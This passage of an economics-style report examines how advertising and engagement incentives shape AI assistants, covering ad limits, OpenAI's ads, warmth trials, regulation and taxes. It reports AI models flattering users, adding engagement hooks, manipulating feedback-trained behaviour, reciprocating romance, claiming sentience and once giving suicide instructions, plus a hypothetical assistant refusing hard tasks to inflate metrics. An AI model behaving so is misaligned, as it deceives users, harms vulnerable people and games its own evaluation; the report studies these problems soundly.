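The firm in the model also has no competitors. If it did, a subscriber whose price rose by $1.50 might switch to another assistant instead of accepting a worse plan from the same one. Users in the model differ only in how much they value quality, which leaves out anyone who wants an excellent assistant and doesn't mind ads.

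### A limit on ads

Banning ads would remove the money that pays for service to people with little to spend, while leaving them unlimited could make that service barely worth having. Ji and colleagues show that a limit in between is sometimes best for users. In their example, the heaviest advertising destroys 90% of a service's usefulness, and ad revenue depends more on quality (λ = 0.5 and r = 0.18). In the same dollar terms as before:

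| Limit on ad load | Average net benefit per user |
|---|---|
| Complete ban | $1.67 |
| 78% of the maximum | $1.96 |
| No limit | $1.26 |

The moderate limit makes plans with ads more useful to the people on them. It also helps people on better plans, because they can now switch to a decent lower plan, so the firm has to leave them more of the benefit to keep them.

Tightening the limit can reduce the average benefit, even when a ban is better than no limit. As the limit falls from 78%, the average benefit drops because the firm stops providing useful service to most of the people who value it least. The benefit rises again as the limit approaches zero, because people in the middle get a better service.

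In the earlier example, where ads destroyed 60% of usefulness, tightening the limit slightly from the maximum would make users worse off on average. But a complete ban would leave them better off than no limit, at $1.67 instead of $1.38. A regulator who tried a small restriction could therefore wrongly conclude that a large one would also hurt users.

These results support a moderate limit on advertising only where ads make an assistant much less useful and also pay for much of the service. Nobody has measured either effect for a real assistant, and a 90% loss of usefulness seems far too high for a labelled ad below an answer. The limit in the model also covers everything about advertising that makes an assistant less useful, including people's reluctance to share information, so it can't be converted directly into a number of ads per conversation.

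Cheaper computation may reduce advertising even without a rule limiting it. Ji and colleagues find that it leads the firm to improve its service and cut the ad load for some users, because ads now spoil something more valuable. In one example, halving the cost of computation raised total ad revenue by about 3.6% although nobody saw more ads. In the boiler conversation, by contrast, cheaper computation made extra replies with ads more profitable. The results differ because Ji and colleagues don't model how long a conversation lasts.

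Neither this model nor the one by Zhang and colleagues lets the firm design replies that keep people talking. In both, ads put people off, whereas an addictive design would draw them in, so neither can be used to estimate how much an assistant would drag out its answers.

### What the companies do

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), logged-in adults see them on the free plan and the Go subscription, but not on Plus, Pro or the plans for businesses and schools. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. Go costs $8 a month in the US, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026).

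Like the menu in Ji and colleagues' model, this one has ads on the cheapest plans and none on the expensive ones. This doesn't confirm their predictions about quality and prices, because a firm could choose the same menu for other reasons.

ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. Its US pilot was earning at a rate of $100 million a year within six weeks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports a rate of $1 billion by 31 August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a peak that may not last. Advertisers could buy ChatGPT ads in 63 countries by late September, according to Rijo's *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed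 a $1bn run rate* (2026).

OpenAI's ad revenue of $3 billion a year is less than $3 for each of its more than a billion weekly users. Meta's 18 cents per daily user per day comes to about $66 a year. OpenAI has told investors to expect $100 billion of ad revenue in 2030 from 2.75 billion weekly users, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That would be about $36 per user, at least 12 times the current figure. To reach it, OpenAI would have to show each person many more ads, charge far more for them, or both.

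How an AI firm charges for ads affects which conversations make it money. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that advertisers at first paid each time ChatGPT showed an ad, and from May could pay per click instead. By August, most campaigns paid for clicks or used bids aimed at results such as sales. When advertisers pay per view, the firm earns money from every additional reply that shows an ad, but when they pay per click, it earns money only if the user clicks. Charging per click therefore gives the firm less reason to prolong a conversation and more reason to steer it towards something to buy.

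Advertisers may not be satisfied with the results of ChatGPT ads so far. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) noted that some advertising agencies were complaining about poor performance just before OpenAI announced the $1B milestone. OpenAI cited an online shop that earned three times what it spent on ads, but this is a single example that OpenAI chose itself. If most advertisers do worse, OpenAI will be under pressure to make its ads more persuasive or harder to miss.

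OpenAI says that ads in ChatGPT don't influence its answers, and that they are labeled and visually separate from those answers. The ads first appeared below the answers. OpenAI matches them to the topic of the conversation and, depending on a person's settings, to past chats. It doesn't show ads to users it believes are under 18 or near topics such as health and politics. TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* reports OpenAI's statement that the ads run on separate systems from the chat model.

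Using separate systems for ads and answers makes it harder for an individual advertiser to buy a favourable answer. But the company still has an interest in conversations that attract valuable ads, which could influence how it trains the next model or which changes it keeps. OpenAI addresses part of this concern with a published principle: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on internet policy, objects that OpenAI wrote its principles in the present tense and didn't commit itself to keeping them. This is only partly fair, because OpenAI's February announcement listed things that "will always remain true", including independent answers and private conversations, though the list doesn't mention the time users spend. Communicate reports that Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, has warned that commercial pressure could weaken early safeguards,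 as it did at Facebook.

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues for keeping the company's assistant, Claude, free of ads. Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions. It argues that even ads outside the answers would give it an incentive to make people stay longer and return more often, even though the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also expects advertising incentives to spread once a company's revenue targets depend on advertising.

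The argument about length fits the table of costs above. The argument about return visits separates the two business models less clearly, because people rarely renew a subscription they don't use. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI for subscribers, so it benefits if people distrust ads. Its promise isn't permanent, and it says only that it will be open about its reasons if it has to reconsider.

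Other companies connect conversations and ads in different ways. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* points out that Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, had ads before ChatGPT did. Ji and colleagues cite Microsoft's statement that whole conversations help it choose more relevant ads, and Google's explanation that it uses both the search query and the text of an AI Overview to choose the accompanying ads.

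Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads across its other apps. A conversation can therefore earn advertising money even if the assistant shows no ads, because it can reveal what someone might later buy on Instagram. This can give Meta a reason to keep people talking to the assistant. In September 2026, Meta also introduced paid bundles that allow more use of AI features requiring a lot of computation.

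### Do ads make people trust the replies less?

Experiments suggest that people trust an assistant less when they notice that a recommendation is an ad, but that they don't always notice. Ji and colleagues summarise two such experiments. Haofei Qin and colleagues (2026) found that users trusted the AI less when a product was labelled as an ad, even if they had asked for that kind of product, because the assistant seemed less neutral. Tang and colleagues (2025) found that users can miss sponsored recommendations in a chatbot's reply even when the chatbot discloses them.

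Together, these findings mean that an honest firm loses some trust when it labels ads clearly. Companies could keep that trust, even if they don't deserve it, by making the labels easier to overlook, so high trust isn't enough to show that ads are harmless.

OpenAI reported in March that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them, but it gave no figures and didn't explain what it measured. The result is still plausible, because a separate box below an answer interferes less than a paid recommendation inside it. OpenAI has said it will explore "more native" ways for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT, which might bring its ads closer to the kind that Tang and colleagues tested.

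People may also respond to ads by telling the assistant less. In a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants cited by Ji and colleagues, 27% said they would be less willing to use personalisation once ads arrived. This would make answers worse even if ads had no influence on them. A boiler owner who leaves out the model number to avoid ads for new boilers may get advice about the wrong valve. But survey answers are weak evidence of what people will do, and Communicate mentions other research in which about four in five users said they would accept ads in exchange for free access.

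Rosendo-Rios and Shukla tested how ads affect people's engagement with a single search on an AI service. Text, image and video ads had the same effect, but longer ads led to more engagement than shorter ones. The researchers suggest that very short ads irritate people without telling them anything. The finding concerns how people responded to the service, and a longer ad still delays the answer they came for.

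## Do AI assistants in use hold people longer than is useful to them?

AI assistants probably keep some people using them longer than is useful, but there is no good evidence that they do this to most users. The question involves three separate claims: that firms choose the models people use most, that models behave in ways that prolong use, and that users are worse off as a result. Each could be true without the next, since a firm that selects for engagement might end up with a more helpful model, and a model that prolongs conversations might waste only a few seconds of people's time.

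### What OpenAI counts as success

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave ChatGPT having done what they came for. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. It also began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

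A firm that measures return visits by counting daily users gains nothing on that measure by dragging out a conversation, because someone who asks one question counts the same as someone who talks for five hours. But most problems don't come up every day. The boiler owner may need help twice a winter, so a firm that wants to see them daily has to offer something other than repairs, such as companionship. People may also come back because they have become attached to the assistant.

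The statement does not explain how OpenAI finds out whether people did what they came for.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. It also fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

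OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem partly to users' ratings. OpenAI trains its models by scoring replies they write and making the high-scoring kinds more likely. The update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main score, which had limited sycophancy.

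Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a firm combines two scores:

total score = (1 − w) × quality + w × user rating

where w is the weight on ratings. An honest reply scores 0.9 for quality but only 0.6 for its rating, because some people dislike hearing that they are wrong. A flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If w is 0.3, the honest reply wins by 0.81 to 0.76. If w is 0.5, the flattering reply wins by 0.80 to 0.75, and training produces more flattery although nobody at the firm asked for it.

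Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and saw good results in their ratings, their preferences between replies, and how they used the model. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

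*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation of the same episode, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said people who tried this version were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the version was too eager to keep the conversation going.

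In both accounts, good results with users outweighed the doubts of staff. It is less certain how much return visits mattered, because the evidence comes from unnamed employees, although OpenAI does list usage among the things it measured. OpenAI seems to have chosen a version that people liked and returned to, and that version also tended to keep them talking, but neither account shows that OpenAI wanted longer conversations.

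After withdrawing the update, OpenAI went back to a version from March that was also sycophantic, to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. In August 2025, it introduced GPT-5, which flattered people less, and some users complained that it was colder. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals that included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

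A firm could set a target like this without neglecting its users, since a more useful assistant would also attract more of them. Hannah Wong, OpenAI's spokesperson, told the newspaper that the company is building ChatGPT to help people reach their goals, and gave the same reason for tracking return visits as the August statement. But if some people use ChatGPT for the flattery, releasing a less flattering model would make the target harder to meet. This evidence comes from one company in one year, and its rivals may choose between versions differently.

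### Why short tests favour warm models

A firm that tests a model for only a few days may choose one that people like less after a month. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one AI model that differed in how much they behaved like a friend. The researchers set this by adjusting the model's internal calculations, on a scale from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm, with jokes, simulated emotions and claims of personal experience). Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

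After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions as 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people came to find the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. On average, they did not find the warm versions more helpful. A firm that asked people to choose after one conversation would therefore overestimate how much they value warmth.

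AI firms seem to have made their models warmer. Kirk and colleagues used an AI model to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that friend-like behaviour increased by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 scored about 0.3 on the researchers' scale of warmth. Participants became most attached to models at 0.5 and less attached at 1, where the warmth seemed to put them off.

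### How often models try to prolong a conversation

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes experiments which suggest that training models on user feedback can produce more than flattery. It also compares the models' behaviour with real incidents, and notes that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do very harmful things happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This suggests a link, but there are only a few such cases, and other platforms may use similar training without disclosing it.

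A more systematic test, *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), sent 969 messages to 26 models and used another AI model to judge the replies. It defines an engagement hook as any tactic that extends the conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependence beyond what the user asked for, such as a cliffhanger at the end of a reply. The test also covers eight other behaviours, including flattery and failing to correct users who seem to think they are talking to a person.

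Claude Opus 4.6 used a hook in about 36% of the cases that tested for one. The same rate can't be assumed for its everyday replies, because Huang and colleagues chose or rewrote messages, mostly casual or personal ones, that had already produced unwanted behaviour in older models. Requests for spreadsheet formulas, for example, would probably produce fewer hooks.

Across all nine behaviours, five of the 26 models failed these shares of the checks:

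| Model | Released | Share of checks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 28.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 19.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | 13.8% |

Grok went from the worst result to the best in 19 months, and Grok 4.7 also had the lowest rate for hooks. Developers can therefore remove much of this behaviour, and a model can be good at other things without it. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason made almost no difference to its overall result, so the failures do not seem to come from too little reasoning.

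The messages became public in May 2026, so developers could have trained the September models to do well on them. Huang and colleagues tested for this with 229 longer conversations that they kept secret. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again did best, failing 20.1% and 24.0% of the checks.

Some companion apps, which offer AI characters for friendship or romance, use emotional manipulation when people try to end a conversation, according to research cited by Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. A goodbye is a good moment to test for retention tactics because the user has just made clear that they want to stop. An assistant might still have a good reason to add something, such as a reminder to close a valve the user has opened, but making the person feel guilty about leaving doesn't help them. These findings concern companion apps,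 and assistants that people mainly use for practical help may behave differently.

### Why long romantic conversations do not show cause

Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. After either the person or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages.

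This is a correlation, and it could arise even if romantic messages had no effect on how long people stay. Suppose someone exchanges 100 messages with a chatbot on lonely evenings and 40 on other evenings, and writes romantic messages only when lonely. Halfway through, the romantic conversations have 50 messages left, two and a half times the 20 left in the others, but loneliness explains the whole difference. People may also express affection because a conversation is going well, in which case they would have continued anyway.

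The sample is also skewed toward people harmed by chatbots. Many participants came from a support group for such people, some had appeared in news stories, and the researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusion. The data therefore exclude people who flirted with a chatbot and then stopped without coming to harm. To find out whether romance prolongs conversations, researchers would have to randomly vary whether the chatbot returns a person's affection and let people stay as long as they like. Kirk and colleagues randomly varied warmth, but they fixed the length of the conversations.

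The logs are better evidence of how the chatbots behaved. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it in return within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. A developer could change this behaviour whether or not it lengthens conversations.

What the user writes also shapes the conversation. Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, discuss the journalist Kevin Roose's two-hour conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Roose treated the chatbot as a person with feelings, and it eventually declared its love. When he asked for help buying a rake, it went back to businesslike answers. Roine and colleagues argue that chatbots constantly affirm what users say in order to maximise engagement. The transcripts they examine contain plenty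 of affirmation, but can't show why developers' training produced it or whether people would have left sooner without it.

### What people who rely on assistants report

For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used AI models at least once a week for emotional support. Eight also kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks such as schoolwork and drifted into personal matters without noticing. One participant noticed only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?"

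Participants valued being able to talk to the assistant immediately, at little cost and without feeling judged. They also described becoming dependent on it and continuing to use it although they knew the risks. Several had given up on therapy because of the price. One wanted to talk to a person instead of a bot but had nobody.

These interviews with a small group can show how people understand their own use, but not how common their experiences are or what a different design would have changed. They also cannot establish the title's claim that firms optimise for engagement. But they do help explain why long use is hard to judge from outside. If someone would otherwise talk to nobody, an hour with an assistant may be a good use of the evening, even if a better assistant could have given the same comfort in half the time.

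### What trials find about harm

Trials lasting a few weeks have found that AI assistants have little effect on the average person's mental health. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, a month of talking to a warm assistant instead of a cold one made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm assistant, but this benefit faded over the month.

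The warm versions did make people more attached. Participants who used them reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and more interest in future AI companionship, also by about 6 points. Kirk and colleagues also tracked how each person's feelings changed and found that about 45% came to both like and want the AI more, while 23% came to want it more but like it less. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, roughly one more person came to want the AI more while liking it less.

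This trial is the best experimental evidence that a design can hold people without benefiting them. The effect resembles addictiveness as Ichihashi and Kim define it, except that the warm versions were more attractive at first, so people would be more likely to start using them. The evidence is limited because the trial measured how much people wanted the AI through surveys, and did not measure whether they would have spent more time with it.

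Smaller trials point in a similar direction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. A trial of this size could easily miss a small effect.

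In a trial, Zhao and colleagues asked 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI for either two weeks or a single day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group compared with the one-day group, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also met others in person more often, but their mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

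The result needs some caution, because 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey but only 74% of the one-day group did. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for this. Everyone in the trial was also willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial left out the people who value AI most.

Long conversations do not seem to be what made these people lonelier. Participants who had spent more time a day on AI before the trial did not benefit more from stopping, but those who had had an account for longer did. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. When they gave it up, some asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. An assistant that answered every question in ten seconds could have the same effect on loneliness, because it would still take away the reason to ask someone else.

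Other studies connect heavy use with worse outcomes but don't establish the cause. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may have used it more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being, but the companionship may not be the cause.

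Flattery may do harm that is hard to detect in a few weeks. Vecchione and colleagues summarise research by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training models to be warm makes them more sycophantic, especially towards people who reveal that they are vulnerable. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, prolonged exposure to sycophantic AI was associated with declining satisfaction with human company. If people find their friends less rewarding after talking to an assistant, they have more reason to go back to it.

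### Serious harm to a few people

A small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. They also describe Adam Raine, a teenager who began by using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later discussed suicide with it. ChatGPT gave him instructions for tying a noose before he took his life in April 2025. His parents have sued OpenAI.

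After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, and of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so those shares represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Some of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, so these are not counts of people it harmed. Trials reveal little about such cases partly because they are so rare. If Kirk and colleagues' 2,028 participants were typical of ChatGPT's users, only one or two would have shown signs of psychosis or mania.

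### Time saved and time lost

Like a feed, an assistant can waste some of people's time and still leave them better off overall. Whether they end up better off depends largely on how much time it saves them, and there is little evidence on everyday use.

In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who gave up AI did not spend significantly more or less time working. AI may have been saving them little time, or they may have worked the same hours and got less done. The trial did not measure how much they produced. Zhao and colleagues cite workplace experiments as evidence that AI assistance has benefits, and they don't recommend giving it up permanently.

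Work-related requests to ChatGPT also fell from 51.6% of the total in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026, according to OpenAI figures reported in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026). The figures cover personal accounts and exclude business customers and OpenAI's coding agent. Practical guidance is now the most common topic. Many personal requests don't lead to a finished document or solved problem that could be compared with the time spent. For example, if someone talks for an hour about whether to change careers, we can't tell from the number of messages whether the time was well spent.

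### Telling a helpful question from a hook

A follow-up question is helpful if the reply could improve the answer enough to justify the time it takes to reply. Suppose an assistant names the right valve 60% of the time without knowing the boiler's model and 95% of the time when it knows the model, and opening the wrong valve costs $10. Asking for the model is then worth 35% of $10, or $3.50. If the owner needs half a minute to look and reply, the question takes 10 cents' worth of their time.

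An offer to explain more at the end of a complete answer can also be worth making. Perhaps one owner in five would like to know how to stop the boiler losing pressure again, and would gain 50 cents from the explanation after subtracting the value of the time spent reading it. The offer is then worth 10 cents on average, and reading the offer takes about three seconds, or one cent of the owner's time.

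By contrast, suppose the assistant names the valve and then asks whether the owner would like to hear about the one mistake that ruins most boilers. It could have included the warning in its answer, so the question adds a message without adding information. This is a conversational version of delaying an answer, which can make money for a service funded by attention.

The length of a conversation is a poor guide to whether an assistant's questions are useful to the user. OpenAI wrote in its August statement that if someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help them think it through rather than simply give an answer. That takes longer than saying yes or no, but is probably better for the user.

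People can usually recognise a hook. In a check by Huang and colleagues, pairs of human judges agreed about hooks in 19 of 20 replies. AI judges were less reliable, and one, GPT-5.4, agreed with the humans only 57.5% of the time. Slightly rewording the user's message changed the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons, more often than for any other behaviour. A single score for how often a model uses hooks is therefore a rough measure.

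A firm could test whether closing questions help users by removing them from the replies to a random half of its users. If those users sent fewer messages but finished their tasks as often as the other half, the questions had mostly been prolonging the chat. If more of them came back the next day with the same problem, the questions had been helping. Counting how many people accept an offer of more help would not be enough, because people say yes on impulse to things they would rather have skipped. The firm would also have to ask them afterwards whether the extra reply had been worth their time.

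## Which remedies do the models and trials support?

The models and trials support limits on particular design features, and tools that help people limit their own use, more strongly than they support a tax on all the time people spend. The European Union and some American states have proposed or passed rules on addictive features, many of them for children, but the proposed tax on capturing attention has not been tried.

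### A tax on attention capture

Belgroun and colleagues propose a Pigouvian tax, which charges a firm for the harm it does to others. In their model, platforms sell people's attention to advertisers, and the right rate is

tax per hour = cost of the last hour to society − cost of the last hour to the platform

at the number of hours that is best for everyone.

Suppose advertisers buy 10 billion hours of attention at 20 cents each, and every hour does 6 cents of harm that nobody pays for. Advertisers buy a billion fewer hours for each extra cent they pay, and platforms supply a billion fewer for each cent less they keep. A tax of 6 cents an hour then cuts the total to 7 billion hours. Advertisers pay 23 cents and platforms keep 17, so they share the tax equally, whichever of them sends the money to the government. If advertisers could move to television more easily and bought two billion fewer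 hours for each extra cent, they would pay 22 cents and platforms would keep 16.

This calculation leaves out what users gain from a free service. If the last hour did 6 cents' worth of harm but was worth 4 cents to the user after subtracting the value of their time, the right tax would be 2 cents. If the hour was worth 9 cents, the right policy would be a subsidy.

Nobody knows these values well. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's estimate of what self-control problems cost users works out at about nine cents per hour of social media use. That figure is an average over wanted and unwanted hours, and it excludes harm to other people.

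Because harm is so hard to price, Belgroun and colleagues discuss a simpler tax on time above a limit, which Carnovale and Ramirez proposed in 2022. The platform pays a charge on each user's time above the limit, based on what that extra time earns it. With a limit of two hours a day and a charge equal to the full 20 cents an hour it earns, a platform would gain nothing from keeping someone for a third hour. It might stop sending notifications to people close to the limit, but it would still gain from stretching a half-hour visit to two hours.

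A limit at least directs the tax towards heavy users, which makes sense because unwanted use varied widely between people in the 2020 experiment. Belgroun and colleagues suggest a similar charge for notifications above a set number.

Firms might respond to the tax in unhelpful ways. A company could split its service into several apps to stay below a threshold, although switching between them might give people a natural point to stop. If the tax rose with the number of ads, a platform might show more of them to the people most likely to click. Applying the tax only to very large platforms, which the EU defines as those with more than 45 million monthly users there, would spare small firms, including exploitative ones.

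Belgroun and colleagues know of no country with such a tax. Uganda taxed social media in 2018, but it charged users instead of companies and aimed more at silencing critics than at protecting anyone. The researchers see a better precedent in the noise taxes that airlines pay at some French airports to fund measures against noise.

### What the tax would do to a useful service

Consider a free app that reminds people to take their medicine. Each reminder is worth ten cents to the user and earns the app half a cent from advertising. A one-cent tax on each notification would make the reminders unprofitable, so the app would stop sending them. Taxing only notifications after the first three each day would preserve the reminders for most users, but someone who takes four pills at different times would lose the fourth.

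The two-firm model shows the same problem. The tax that corrects the firms' effort when a unit is worth 1 to users would cut the net benefit from 8 to 5 if a unit were worth 3.

Belgroun and colleagues recognise that an hour of a good YouTube course may be worth more than an hour of short videos. They propose an "Attention Harvesting Scale" that would grade products by their practices and risks, which would help set the tax. A regulator who could grade practices reliably could also restrict the worst ones directly, so the tax is most useful for practices that are harmful in some services and helpful in others.

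### Taxes on digital advertising

An advertising tax is easier to collect because firms already record their revenue. Belgroun and colleagues cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who favour one because it would encourage firms to move to subscriptions. Belgroun and colleagues also mention a proposal to limit how much advertising spending companies can deduct from their taxable income.

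Whether a tax on advertising revenue would make a service less addictive depends on what addictive features cost to build. In Ichihashi and Kim's two-hour example, where more addictive features cost more, a tax of half of advertising revenue would cut each platform's addictiveness from 0.25 to about 0.13 and raise the user's benefit from 0.855 to 0.966. If the features cost nothing, the platforms would keep addictiveness at 0.51, because they would still earn money from each extra minute of use. Autoplay and notifications probably cost close to nothing. A charge that takes all the revenue from time above a limit avoids this problem, because platforms would earn nothing from the extra minutes.

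Advertisers may bear much of the cost of a tax on digital advertising. Austria has had a 5% tax since 2020, and Google responded by adding a 5% charge to bills for ads shown there.

A high tax could also lead firms to charge users or close free services. In Ji and colleagues' model, an AI firm without advertising offers nothing useful to people who place a low value on its service. Users could lose far more than the tax raises, judging by the payment people ask for to give up a platform. However, the TikTok experiment suggests that these amounts exaggerate the loss when everyone leaves together, and a modest tax on a very profitable platform is more likely to reduce its profits than to close it.

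### Telling users more

Disclosure rules address a lack of information, so they do little in the models where users already know how addictive a service is or how long it will make them wait. They could help naive users, but only if those users read and understand what the firm discloses.

*Attention manipulation and information overload* (Persson, 2018) shows how a firm can defeat a disclosure rule. A firm that must reveal an unattractive feature can bury it among irrelevant details. If the law requires a simple format, the firm can make the product itself more complicated, so that people have to understand more features to judge it.

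As an illustration, suppose a service is worth $7 to a user, but half of all such services have a hidden feature that does $10 of harm. The user can study three statements before deciding. Without any disclosure, the user joins, because the expected harm is only $5. The rule's effect depends on how the firm complies:

| What the user can read | User's average benefit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.00 |
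| One statement about the harmful feature | $3.50 |
| The same statement among 29 irrelevant ones | $2.15 |
| Ten statements about ten features, each with a 50% chance of doing $1 of harm | $2.00 |

In the third row, the user has only a 10% chance of finding the important statement. If the time spent reading is worth more than 15 cents, the user is better off not reading. In the last row, every statement is relevant and easy to understand. But even if the three that the user reads all reveal harm, the expected total is $6.50, so the disclosure never changes the user's decision to join.

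Persson concludes on theoretical grounds that regulators may need to control how products are designed as well as how firms describe them. Some labels may still work, since a single grade is harder to bury than a long notice. Belgroun and colleagues suggest an "AI-Score" from A to E, modelled on the Nutri-Score for food, which would lower an app's grade for features such as autoplay and hidden tracking. This might encourage firms to remove those features, but firms could also concentrate on whatever the grade counts. Research on smoking suggests that information alone often has a limited effect on behaviour.

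### Measuring finished tasks and later satisfaction

Time spent on a service can rise when the service gets worse. Changing the firm's evaluation metric addresses this problem and could also improve what creators make, since users in the model by Immorlica and colleagues did best when the platform ranked posts by quality.

The timing of the measurement matters. OpenAI's sycophantic update got good immediate ratings, and people's preference for warm AI models shrank over 20 conversations. The assistant's developer could ask the boiler owner a week later whether the boiler still holds its pressure. A platform could turn off a feature for a random group of users for a month and then ask whether they want it back.

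These measures can mislead too. Suppose 60 of an assistant's 100 users are satisfied, and half of the other 40 leave before the firm surveys them. Measured satisfaction is then 75%, and the firm could raise it further by driving out the remaining critics. The survey has to cover everyone who started using the assistant, including those who left. Similarly, a firm that measures the share of tasks its assistant finishes could raise that share by having it refuse difficult ones.

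Firms have adopted better metrics when they expected to profit from them, as Google did when it halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages. A law that prescribed a metric would be hard to enforce, because a firm could report one number to the regulator and make decisions with another. Regulators could more easily require firms to report the results of specific experiments.

### Off switches and control over ranking

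Giving people control over a feed addresses the gap between what they choose on impulse and what they want on reflection. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling.

The Bluesky trial gives some support for alternative rankings, but the researchers assigned people to feeds, so it doesn't show that many of them would have changed the setting themselves. Most people in the 2020 experiment did use a tool that limited their time, after setting it up with help from a survey.

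The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would go further. Its Article 17 covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for using a service on consecutive days, and some interactions with AI. It mostly requires companies to let people switch these features off (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). The Commission considered turning them off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer's experience.

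The default matters because few people change it. Suppose 60% of users would gain $1 a month from having autoplay off, the other 40% would lose $1, and only one person in ten ever changes a setting. Compared with autoplay on for everyone, adding an off switch gains users an average of 6 cents a month. Turning autoplay off by default gains them 24 cents, even though most of the people who like autoplay lose out. If only 45% would gain from having it off, that default would leave users worse off by an average of 4.5 cents.

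So the case for off-by-default depends on how many people would choose the feature if choosing were easy. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that, among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted consumers to opt in. These respondents already favoured regulation, so an experiment with different defaults would be better evidence.

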